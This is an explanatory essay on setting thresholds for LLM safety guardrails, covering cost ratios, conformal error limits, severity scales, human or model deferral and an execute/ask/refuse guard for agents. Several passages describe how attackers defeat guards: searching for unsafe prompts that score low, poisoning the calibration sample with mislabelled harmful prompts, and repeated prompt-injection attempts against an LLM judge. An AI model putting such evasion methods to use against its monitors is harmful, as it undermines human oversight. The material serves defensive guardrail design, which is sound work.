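If OpenGuardrails' scores are calibrated, its three presets, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, only suit services that consider a miss between 0.43 and 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. None of them suits a service that considers a miss ten times as bad. People who can't agree on exactly how bad a catastrophic miss is may still agree that it is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

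*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the decision to release a model. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, evaluators need at least 915 tests without a failure to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. Although the ratio may be debatable, stating it makes it possible to calculate how much evidence the decision requires and judge whether anyone could collect it.

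The implied ratio shows what trade-off was chosen but doesn't justify it. Very high ratios also require more precision than a guard's scores can be shown to have. For example, a ratio of one million gives a threshold of about 0.000001, and a few thousand labelled prompts can't show whether scores that close to zero are calibrated.

Another difficulty is that the cost of a flag can depend on how many other flags there are. If a team can review 500 flags a day, the 501st costs more than the first because it delays the review of other flags or goes unread. An operator facing either difficulty has good reason to set an error limit instead.

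### One day with 100,000 prompts

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, 1,000 of them unsafe. For illustration, the table uses benchmark error rates from Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, first with reasoning at the default threshold and then without reasoning at a 1% false-positive rate. A live service would probably see different rates.

| | 76.9% recall, 15.3% false positives | 40% recall, 1% false positives | No guard |
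|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts caught | 769 | 400 | 0 |
| Unsafe prompts missed | 231 | 600 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 15,147 | 990 | 0 |
| Precision | 4.8% | 28.8% | – |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 false alarms | 17,457 | 6,990 | 10,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 false alarms | 38,247 | 60,990 | 100,000 |

With a cost ratio of 10, meaning that one miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, the setting with 76.9% recall is worse than having no guard. With a ratio of 100, it is the best of the three options. It catches 369 more unsafe prompts than the stricter setting but raises 14,157 more false alarms, or about 38 per extra catch, so it is the better of the two only if the cost ratio is above about 38. This calculation doesn't need calibrated scores because it uses only counts.

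The table also shows why a limit can override the costs. If a person spends one minute on each flag, the higher-recall setting requires 265 hours of review a day and the stricter one requires 23. A company with four reviewers can't use the higher-recall setting, whatever cost ratio it assumes, unless it handles most flags automatically.

### Fixing one error rate

The Neyman-Pearson approach, from the theory of hypothesis tests, sets an upper limit on one error rate and then minimizes the other. In the example, an operator who limits the false-positive rate to 1% must accept a recall of 40%, and one who requires a recall of at least 76.9% must accept 15,147 false alarms a day.

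Limiting false positives makes sense when reviewers' time or users' patience is scarce, and limiting misses makes sense when a single miss can do severe harm. Either limit is equally valid mathematically. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) limits whichever error matters more, which in its cancer diagnosis example is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy.

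Once the limit on one error rate is fixed, the quality of the scores determines how low the other can go. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this classical result to gates that allow or block the actions of AI agents. For each permitted miss rate, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can go below. If a higher score always means stronger evidence of a violation, a simple threshold on the score reaches that minimum. More elaborate rules help only when they add information or make better use of a badly ordered score.

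A limit on false positives can also change which guard looks best. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a small classifier with a reasoning guard trained on the same data. Reasoning did not improve accuracy, and the small classifier had far higher recall at a strict false-positive limit. This agrees with what Chegini and colleagues found when they switched reasoning on and off.

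### Turning safe examples into a threshold

Choosing the threshold that flags 1% of a sample of safe prompts does not reliably keep the error rate within a 1% limit, because the threshold partly fits chance features of the sample. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each and chose thresholds this way for a limit of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate within the limit. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

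Conformal prediction, a family of methods for making statistical guarantees with few assumptions, makes a small correction for sample size. For a limit α on the false-positive rate:

1. Take n safe examples that played no part in training or tuning the guard, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, there are too few examples.
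4. Flag a new item if its score is higher than the k-th score in the list.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a medical study, describes this rule as standard practice. With 999 safe examples and a limit of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, and the 990th-lowest score is the tenth-highest. A new safe prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It scores above the tenth-highest example only if it lands in one of the top ten places, and the probability of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

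The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the rule uses only their order. It also works for any prevalence, because it doesn't use unsafe prompts.

The 1% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new prompts. An operator sets the threshold from just one sample, so the true false-positive rate can be higher or lower. With 999 examples, the rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of calibrations, and it exceeds the 1% limit in about 46%. On a day with 99,000 safe prompts, that range corresponds to about 500 to 1,700 false alarms.

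Real data show the same kind of spread. *RetinaGuard* (2026), a system that screens images of the retina, used a related method to limit how often it accepted an unsafe result. With a target of 5%, the rate averaged 4.9% over random splits of the data, but it was at least 6.9% in a tenth of the splits.

An operator who needs the limit to hold for the one threshold in use has to choose a stricter one. The strictest threshold that a sample can supply is its highest score. That threshold breaks a 1% limit only if none of the n examples falls in the top 1% of safe traffic, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

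n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So the operator needs at least 299 safe examples. The formula comes from Tong and colleagues, who give 59 as the minimum for a 5% limit at the same confidence level. With fewer examples, no threshold taken from the sorted scores can guarantee the limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that the minimum applies only to the examples held back for setting the threshold, not to the training data.

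More examples allow a less strict threshold. The table shows what a 1% limit with 95% confidence requires:

| Safe examples | Threshold | Average true false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% |
| 999 | fifth-highest score | 0.50% |
| 9,999 | roughly the 84th-highest score | a little over 0.8% |

With only 299 examples, the guard's false-alarm rate averages a third of the allowed limit, which lowers its recall somewhat. Safe prompts are usually plentiful, so labelling a few thousand is often worth the effort.

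The operator can limit the miss rate the same way, by sorting the scores of unsafe examples and setting the threshold near the lowest ones, but unsafe examples are much harder to find. To hold misses to 1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs 299 unsafe prompts, with the threshold set at the lowest score among them. If 1% of the traffic is unsafe, collecting that many requires a random sample of about 30,000 prompts. By the same calculation, Kezins and colleagues' pessimistic threshold, set on 100 harmful items, limits the miss rate to about 3% with 95% confidence.

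### When the live traffic differs from the sample

These guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the live items are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined list is equally likely. A public benchmark usually doesn't meet this assumption, but a random sample of last week's safe prompts does if next week's safe prompts come from the same mix of users and topics.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for unsafe prompts that score low. A guarantee on the miss rate then fails, because the new attacks are unlike the ones in the sample. A guarantee on the false-positive rate can still hold, because it concerns only safe prompts, but recall may fall sharply without any change in the number of false alarms. An attacker can also corrupt the sample. In the example with 999 prompts, ten harmful prompts that score near the top and are labeled "safe" are enough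 to raise the threshold to their level.

The guard's own verdicts can also change the traffic. Ray shows that error rates measured without a gate may not apply once blocking affects what comes next. For example, a harmless user whose question the guard blocks may rephrase it three times and get blocked each time, which raises the false-positive rate above what the calibration sample predicted.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested thresholds of this kind on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. In 16 cases, the threshold came from one dataset and the test items from another, on which the model's error rate was above the target. The results missed the target in 14 of these cases. Adjusting the threshold step by step as feedback arrived did not fix these failures with any of the seven step sizes tested. A guard whose threshold comes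 from a benchmark faces a similar change of data, although these were not guardrail tasks.

### ConformalGuard

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared the conformal threshold with ordinary ones, using a collection of 39,935 public emails. Three classifiers gave the emails suspicion scores: BERT, an older and much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, and two general LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which received only instructions. The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. They set the ordinary thresholds on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails and the conformal threshold on a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails, then tested both kinds on 7,991 other emails.

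| Classifier | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | False positives, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three classifiers. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression made no difference for the two LLMs, because neither method can separate emails that have the same score. No threshold on GPT-4o's scores gave a false-positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%, so meeting the 1% target lowered recall by 32 points. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this purpose.

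Finer scores helped more than any method of choosing the threshold. When GPT-4o answered with some randomness, a single run had a recall of 28.5% at the conformal threshold. Averaging the scores from three runs increased the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and raised recall to 73.2%, with the false-positive rate still at 0.5%.

The drop in Claude's false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% is weaker evidence for the conformal method than it appears. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 4.0%, because a threshold with a true false-positive rate of 4% should flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and a 1% limit allows only 17. Tied scores are a more likely cause. If the threshold falls inside a large group of emails with the same score, flagging every email at or above the threshold flags the whole group. An operator could have avoided this without the conformal method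 by counting the flagged validation emails and raising the threshold to the next score.

For BERT, the ordinary threshold already met the target. With 2% of emails malicious, the conformal threshold reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails by being slightly stricter than the target required.

Bista and colleagues also tried smaller calibration sets for BERT. With 100 legitimate emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was just as large, so some thresholds produced rates above the target. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate emails. When they set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from the Enron collection and tested it on the SpamAssassin collection, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target.

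The task was to find phishing and spam, and 71% of the malicious emails were spam, so the recall figures don't apply to guardrails. The problem with coarse scores still applies, for instance to Bedrock's six values.

### Setting a limit without a score

Some guards have no threshold the operator can adjust. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) studied general LLMs that are given a policy in their instructions and answer only "block" or "allow". They note that Anthropic's interface for Claude does not offer log-probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. The operator can still change the instructions, so Jawad and colleagues search for a wording that keeps the miss rate below a limit and blocks as few benign items as possible.

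Their simpler procedure writes 20 candidate instructions using training data, then tests each on attacks outside that data. It uses the number of misses to calculate an upper bound on each candidate's true miss rate. It discards any candidate whose bound exceeds the limit and, from the rest, keeps the one that lets through the largest number of benign items. Testing 20 candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. For a 10% limit on misses with 90% confidence, a single candidate that misses nothing needs 22 test attacks to qualify, while one of 20 candidates needs 51.

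Jawad and colleagues tested this on two datasets of prompt injections with two LLMs and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. In four of the twelve settings, none of the 20 candidate instructions qualified. A second procedure, which rewrites the instructions after each round of results and has restricted access to the test attacks to prevent overfitting, found a qualifying candidate in all twelve. The 20 instructions selected across both procedures all stayed within their limits on new data from the same source.

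Meeting the limit often meant blocking many benign items. With the second procedure's instructions and a 10% limit, GPT-5.4-mini as the judge missed 1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in outside content, but blocked 22% of the benign items. At that rate, the day with 99,000 safe prompts would produce 21,780 false alarms. With a 30% limit, the judge missed 18% of the attacks and blocked 11% of the benign items.

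A limit on the miss rate per prompt doesn't limit an attacker's success over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 88% of the time. In a test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Jawad and colleagues gave a simulated attacker up to 100 attempts per item. With instructions from one ordinary optimiser, the judge let through 80% of the attacks within 40 attempts. With instructions chosen under the 10% limit, it let through at most 7% even after 100, but it also blocked 42% of the benign items in BIPIA, so much of the robustness may have come from blocking so many inputs.

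### Limits that no useful threshold can meet

A guard can satisfy any limit on misses by blocking everything. Ray points out that a guard may meet a conformal guarantee this way, and the rules in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) accept no input if no threshold passes the test. When a guarantee covers one error rate, an operator should therefore also check the measured value of the other.

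The error limit also needs a stated denominator. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong, which is 20% of the accepted queries but 2% of all queries. In the stricter setting of the 100,000-prompt example, the 990 false alarms are 1% of the safe prompts but 71% of the flagged prompts.

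Conformal risk control, the general method that Sun and colleagues build on, can limit the average of any bounded loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold rises. This includes false-positive rates and miss rates but not precision, which can rise or fall as the threshold rises. A guarantee that at least half of all flags will be correct therefore needs a different test.

Some targets also require a minimum amount of blocking. Kotte shows that a system that may withhold answers has to withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of them to reach an error rate of α among released answers, where μ is the error rate without withholding. For a guard, μ is the prevalence of unsafe prompts and α is their permitted share among the prompts that pass. If 1% of the traffic is unsafe and the operator allows 0.1% among passed prompts, even a perfect guard has to block at least 0.9% of all prompts.

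Real guards need to block far more traffic. The setting with 76.9% recall blocks 15.9% of traffic, and 0.27% of what passes is still unsafe. Kotte attributes part of this gap to how well the score ranks items, which changing the threshold cannot improve.

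## Adding a third answer, a severity scale or human review

A score estimates how likely a text is to break the policy. It doesn't measure severity, which is the amount of harm the text could do. Suppose a guard scores a playground insult 0.97 and a vaguely worded question about growing a dangerous pathogen 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the insult and passes the question. If a missed insult does 1 unit of harm and a missed pathogen question does 10,000, the expected harm is 0.97 units from passing the insult and 3,000 units from passing the question.

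A separate threshold for each category solves part of the problem, but severity also varies within a category. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of answers to a question about building a bomb, which range from an educational remark about past bombings, through a general outline of the process, to step-by-step instructions with a link to materials.

### Whether the score already tracks severity

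Yin and colleagues wrote severity rules for 11 harmful topics. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 depend on factors such as how actionable the response is and whether it targets one person or a whole group. They built a test set of 988 responses, had people check the levels, and examined the probability that three guards assigned to "unsafe".

The BingoGuard paper concluded that the probability a guard assigns to "unsafe" is only weakly correlated with severity. For Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average probability did not rise steadily from level 1 to level 4. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, the paper's own guard, it was above 0.9 at every level. Of the 279 test questions with more than one response, Llama Guard 3's probabilities ranked the responses in the wrong order of severity for 56, MD-Judge's for 70 and BingoGuard's for 80.

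The share of responses that each guard flagged gives a different impression:

| Guard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Llama Guard 3 passed about 90% of the level 1 responses. Each of those must have scored below 0.5, so the average over all level 1 responses can't be higher than about 0.55. The averages above 0.9 make sense only if they exclude the responses it missed. The score therefore carries some information about severity, because guards miss mild violations far more often than severe ones, though many policies would count level 1 as safe. The weak correlation applies to responses that a guard has already flagged, so a reviewer who sorts the flags by score can't rely on seeing the worst ones first.

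### A middle label

The simplest addition to "safe" and "unsafe" is a label between them, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, few training examples were clearly controversial, so the developers used disagreement between models to find more. They split the training data in half and trained two models on one half, with different proportions of safe examples, so that one model flagged more than the other. Both models then labelled the other half, and the developers marked items on which the models disagreed as "controversial". They then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

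The "controversial" label marks items near the boundary between safe and unsafe, regardless of how much harm they could do. For example, a clear but mild insult gets "unsafe", while an ambiguous question about a pathogen may get "controversial".

The better mode depends on whose policy the labels follow. These are F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version on prompts:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
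|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| WildGuardMix test prompts | 88.9% | 85.6% |

The developers suggest that some benchmarks label borderline prompts safe because the LLM will probably answer them safely, while others label them unsafe so that they are blocked before reaching the LLM. The two modes differ less on responses, where the LLM has already answered.

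The report's headline average for English prompts, 90.0% over seven benchmarks, uses the higher of the strict and loose scores on each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2% (strict) or 86.3% (loose). PolyGuard, a guard without a middle label, averages slightly more, at 87.0%. An operator can choose a mode for a service, but needs labelled prompts from that service to know which one fits.

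The developers also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the middle label. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 71.1%, compared with 66.2% in strict mode and 80.9% in loose mode for the version with the label. The three-label guard was thus tested at two operating points and the two-label guard at only one. Adding a second threshold to the two-label guard's score might have worked as well, so the middle label is most useful to operators who can't access the score.

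The same mode can also be much more lenient in one language than in another. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, switching from strict to loose mode lowered F1 from 92.1% to 74.8% in English and from 88.4% to 43.5% in Arabic. Loose mode can only remove flags, so the guard must have labelled a large share of the harmful Arabic prompts "controversial".

### Testing guards at three levels of strictness

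A severity scale gives an operator more settings than the two a middle label allows, and it can separate mild violations from serious ones if people have labelled the data by severity. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this purpose, FlexBench, and a guard.

FlexBench has 4,000 English test items, half of them prompts and half prompts with responses, taken from existing safety datasets. Each item belongs to one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. For each of seven harm categories, a rubric describes the tiers by such features as how clear the intent is, how complete the harmful action is and how widely the harm would spread. The same items then serve three enforcement regimes:

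| Regime | Counts as safe | Counts as unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | benign | low, moderate, high, extreme | 50% |
| Moderate | benign, low | moderate, high, extreme | 37.5% |
| Loose | benign, low, moderate | high, extreme | 25% |

An LLM proposed a category, a tier and a written reason for each item, and five trained annotators checked and corrected the proposals. The annotators then checked each other's items, and a senior annotator settled the remaining differences. With the LLM's help, each annotator's pace rose from about 25 to 90 items per hour. Ding and colleagues report that the LLM and the human annotators agreed on only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. People who start from a machine's proposal may also accept labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

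The researchers gave the existing guards a fair chance to adapt. For guards that answer "safe" or "unsafe", they computed the score from the label tokens and chose a separate threshold for each regime on a validation set. For general LLMs such as GPT-5, they put the regime's rules in the instructions. These are the F1 scores, with a rule that flags everything added for comparison:

| Guard | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
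|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% | 66.7% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| WildGuard | 78.8% | 74.4% | 59.2% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% | 81.2% | 79.5% |
| BingoGuard | 81.8% | 72.5% | 68.3% | 74.8% | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 81.3% | 76.9% |
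| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% | 75.8% | 82.7% | 82.4% |

Ding and colleagues stress how unstable the older guards are. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0% in its best regime to 67.1% in its worst, a relative drop of 19.2%, even with a threshold tuned for each regime. Much of that drop could come from the way the benchmark defines its regimes, because F1 falls when unsafe items are rarer, and the unsafe share is 50% in the strict regime but 25% in the loose one. A guard with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both would have an F1 of 83% in the strict regime and 69% in the loose one.

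Comparisons within a regime don't have this problem, and a severity score still does better in them. In the loose regime for prompts, FlexGuard's F1 is 11 points above Qwen3Guard's. Some of the older guards did no better than flagging everything. WildGuard's figures for responses in the strict and moderate regimes, and both of Llama Guard 3's strict figures, are exactly what flagging everything would produce. Tuning for F1 apparently pushed their thresholds so low that they flagged every item or nearly every item.

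### How FlexGuard learned a severity score

FlexGuard, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, outputs a short rationale, a harm category and a score from 0 to 100. The scale has five 20-point tiers, from benign (0 to 20) to extreme (80 to 100).

The training data, from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, had only safe/unsafe labels. Ding and colleagues therefore had a larger LLM, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score each item according to the rubric. When its score conflicted with the original label, they trusted the label. They squeezed the scores of safe items into the range from 0 to 40 and those of unsafe items into the range from 40 to 100:

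safe item: new score = 0.4 × old score
unsafe item: new score = 40 + 0.6 × old score

An item that Doubao scored 70 gets 28 if its original label is "safe" and 82 if it is "unsafe". This adjustment raised agreement with human severity labels by about two points, to 72.1% for prompts and 65.1% for responses. It also prevents any item labelled "unsafe" from counting as benign or low, however trivial the violation.

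FlexGuard first learned to imitate the rationales and scores, then trained with reinforcement learning. It gained 1 point for naming the right category and lost 1 for naming the wrong one. The reward for the score was 2 points if it matched the target and fell in proportion to its distance from the target, to a minimum of −2. Training with only the category reward lowered the average F1 on prompts from 81.8% to 69.7%.

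An operator can take FlexGuard's threshold from the rubric or tune it. The rubric gives thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the strict, moderate and loose regimes and needs no labelled data. To tune the threshold, the operator needs a small validation set labelled under their own policy, and then tries every threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1. Tuning raised the average only from 80.3% to 81.8% for prompts and from 78.7% to 80.3% for responses, so the rubric thresholds are a sensible start for a new service. GPT-5 had the best average among the competitors on responses, 77.4%, so FlexGuard's lead is about 4%, not the 9.64% given in the paper's text.

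A threshold can't recover distinctions that are missing from the training labels. The best evidence for training on severity comes from training the same base model in two ways. It averaged 64.3% on prompts with tuned thresholds when trained only on safe/unsafe labels, and 77.9% when trained on the adjusted severity scores without any reinforcement learning.

### Five levels for images

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extended graded labels to images. Its dataset has 1.5 million training examples, each for judging an image, a request about an image or a response to such a request. The five levels run from "safe core" through "boundary uncertain" to "unsafe core".

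These names describe agreement among guard models more than severity of harm. For requests and responses, the researchers collected verdicts from Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4. Qwen3Guard has three possible answers and the other two guards have two each, which gives 12 combinations. The researchers assigned each combination to a level according to how often items with that combination were unsafe in two other datasets. Unanimous verdicts became the two core levels, and split verdicts became the three levels between them. A mild violation is therefore "unsafe core" if all three guards mark it as unsafe, but a grave one that divides them gets a middle level. This makes the scale closer to a probability that an item is unsafe than to FlexBench's tiers.

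The guard trained on this data estimates a probability for each level and turns the average level into a score:

score = 100 × (average level − 1) / 4

If the guard assigns all the probability to level 3, the score is 50. If it splits the probability equally between levels 1 and 5, the average is also 3 and the score is again 50. An operator who wants to treat these cases differently needs the five probabilities as well as the score.

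When annotators compared pairs of items, they judged the higher-scoring item riskier in 96.6% of cases if the scores differed by at least 50 points, but in only 34.4% if they differed by less than 5 (many of the rest were ties). In a sample of 600 items, the dataset's original labels exactly matched the level people assigned in 52.5% of cases and came within one level in 83.8%. The 8-billion-parameter guard did better, at 59.8% and 91.7%. It also had the highest average F1 on seven outside benchmarks with images, 79.7% compared with 75.6% for the best earlier guard.

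### A band for review

An operator can send doubtful items to a person or a stronger guard instead of labelling them, which is called deferral. This takes two thresholds. The guard allows items that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and defers those in between. According to *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), deferral builds on a long line of research on classifiers that can abstain.

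Costs determine where the band should lie. As with a single threshold, passing an item with probability p of being unsafe costs p × C_FN on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Let C_R be the cost of a review, and suppose that reviewers are always right. Review is the cheapest option when it costs less than either verdict:

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

This is a version of Chow's rule. In its simplest form, both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, and an item goes to review when the chance that the automatic verdict is wrong exceeds the penalty for a review divided by the penalty for a mistake.

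Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 10 and a review costs 0.3. The band then runs from 0.03 to 0.70:

| Probability unsafe | Cost of passing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.30 | pass |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | review |
| 0.38 | 3.80 | 0.62 | 0.30 | review |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | flag |

The question about the locked door scores 0.38, so it goes to a reviewer. If the loss assigned to a review were above 0.91, no item would go to review, because the better of the two verdicts has an expected loss of at most 0.91, even for the most doubtful item.

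Reviewers' mistakes narrow the band of scores that should go to review. If reviewers miss one unsafe item in ten, the expected loss from reviewing the question about the door is 0.30 + 0.38 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.68, and flagging it becomes the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.62.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities and a score that takes intermediate values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so a band would contain almost nothing. Calibration also affects how many items the guard can decide alone. *UniGuard* reports a test in which the developers tuned a confidence threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of the items in a development set. On new benchmarks, a version trained for calibration decided about three quarters of the items, while one without that training decided about two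 fifths. The F1 of the version without that training can look excellent on the items it decides, because it decides only the easy ones.

### Deferring to a stronger guard

A second guard is cheaper than a human reviewer and answers within moments. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. Their ECE ranged from 6% to 28%, and corrections such as Platt scaling brought it below 2.5% in most cases. A guard with 2 billion parameters then judged every item and deferred the uncertain ones to a guard with 8 billion. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the larger guard's, and running costs fell by 55%.

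If cost is proportional to size, the small guard costs a quarter as much as the large one. A total of 45% then leaves 20% for the large guard, so it judged about one item in five. An operator with labelled data could also choose a band on the raw scores, but calibrated scores let the operator calculate the band from costs.

At best, this arrangement usually comes within a point of the large guard's accuracy. It saves money, but items that both guards misjudge stay wrong. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in companies, points out that deferring to people instead takes human effort and makes the reliability of the whole system depend on the review process.

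### Deferring to people

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied when an LLM that moderates content should hand its decision to a person. They trained a small statistical model to predict whether the LLM's label is correct. Its inputs were the probabilities of the label tokens, the LLM's stated confidence and two special answers that the LLM could give instead of yes or no. One means that evidence is missing, such as the transcript of a video, and the other means that the policy doesn't cover the case. The researchers suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases the policy doesn't cover to improve it, since reviewing those one by one doesn't fix the policy.

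On OpenAI's moderation set, the predictor detected GPT-4o-mini's errors with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the token probabilities alone. The gain was less than a point for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. Results were mixed on a set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and the predictor ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors worse than the token probabilities did.

With GPT-4o-mini on the moderation set, the reported cost of trusting every label was $127. Sending labels for review when the two most likely tokens had similar probabilities cost $132, with 331 reviews. The predictor reduced the cost to $38, with 148 reviews.

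That last figure can't be right as a total cost. The test set had 150 wrong labels, so each error cost about $0.85. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times that, or $0.54. A review that catches an error therefore saves about $0.30, so 148 reviews could save at most $45, leaving a total of at least $82. The figure is wrong because the cost formula adds the cost of every missed error but also subtracts the cost of every caught one, so it counts each catch twice.

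The published figures imply that reviewers caught about 100 errors in the 148 reviews. Counting each error once gives a total cost of about $123, hardly less than the $127 without any review. The simpler method caught about as many errors but needed 331 reviews, for a total of about $219. The predictor is much better at choosing what to review, but at these prices review barely saves money. By Chow's rule, with a ratio of 0.64, review saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed labels are wrong. About two thirds of the labels the predictor selected were wrong, compared with less than a third for the simpler method.

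### Execute, ask or refuse

*SAFETY SENTRY* uses a third answer in a guard for AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only writing text. Before each action, the guard chooses whether to let the agent execute it, ask the user or refuse. It asks about actions that are harmless in themselves but may not be what the user wants, such as an irreversible change to a record, and refuses actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants.

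The guard gives a probability to each answer. If "refuse" is the likeliest, it refuses. Otherwise it compares only the other two:

q = p("execute") / (p("execute") + p("ask"))

The guard executes the action if q is at or above a threshold and asks otherwise. With probabilities of 0.50 for "execute", 0.30 for "ask" and 0.20 for "refuse", q is 0.625, so the guard asks at a threshold of 0.68 and executes at 0.50. Operators can lower the threshold to reduce interruptions, at greater risk, without weakening refusals. The guard refuses when "refuse" is the most likely token, with no adjustable threshold.

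On 1,436 test actions from business applications and public benchmarks, the guard was correct 91.0% of the time at a threshold of 0.68. It asked in 5.1% of the cases where it should have executed, and executed in 5.0% of the cases where it should have asked. The best general LLM, Claude Opus 4.7, was correct 72.7% of the time. The gap is partly due to training, since the guard was trained on examples labelled under the same 14 rules, while the LLMs were only given instructions. On an email service the guard had never seen, its lead was smaller (85.4% correct against 80.8%), and its rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5%.

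The threshold that minimised the sum of the two error rates also varied by application. It was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The developers leave the choice of threshold to the operator and warn that it may take some trial and error.

Asking the user works here because the user wants the agent to do the right thing. A chatbot could ask whether the locked door belongs to the user, but a burglar would say yes. When the user may be the attacker, someone else has to review the request.

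### Objections to more than two answers

According to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a guard that screens prompts before the LLM starts typically has less than 50 milliseconds, while a human reviewer needs at least several seconds. Until the reviewer decides, the service must hold the doubtful prompt, refuse it or let it through. If it refuses every doubtful prompt, users notice no difference from a strict threshold. A third answer changes what users experience only if the service has a third action, such as asking a question, handing the request to a less capable model or giving general information without instructions.

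Adding labels also adds boundaries. A five-label scale has four boundaries instead of one, and someone has to decide where "low" ends and "moderate" begins. That decision is at least as arbitrary as setting a threshold of 0.5. But a severity scale lets operators with different policies use different boundaries on the same labelled data.

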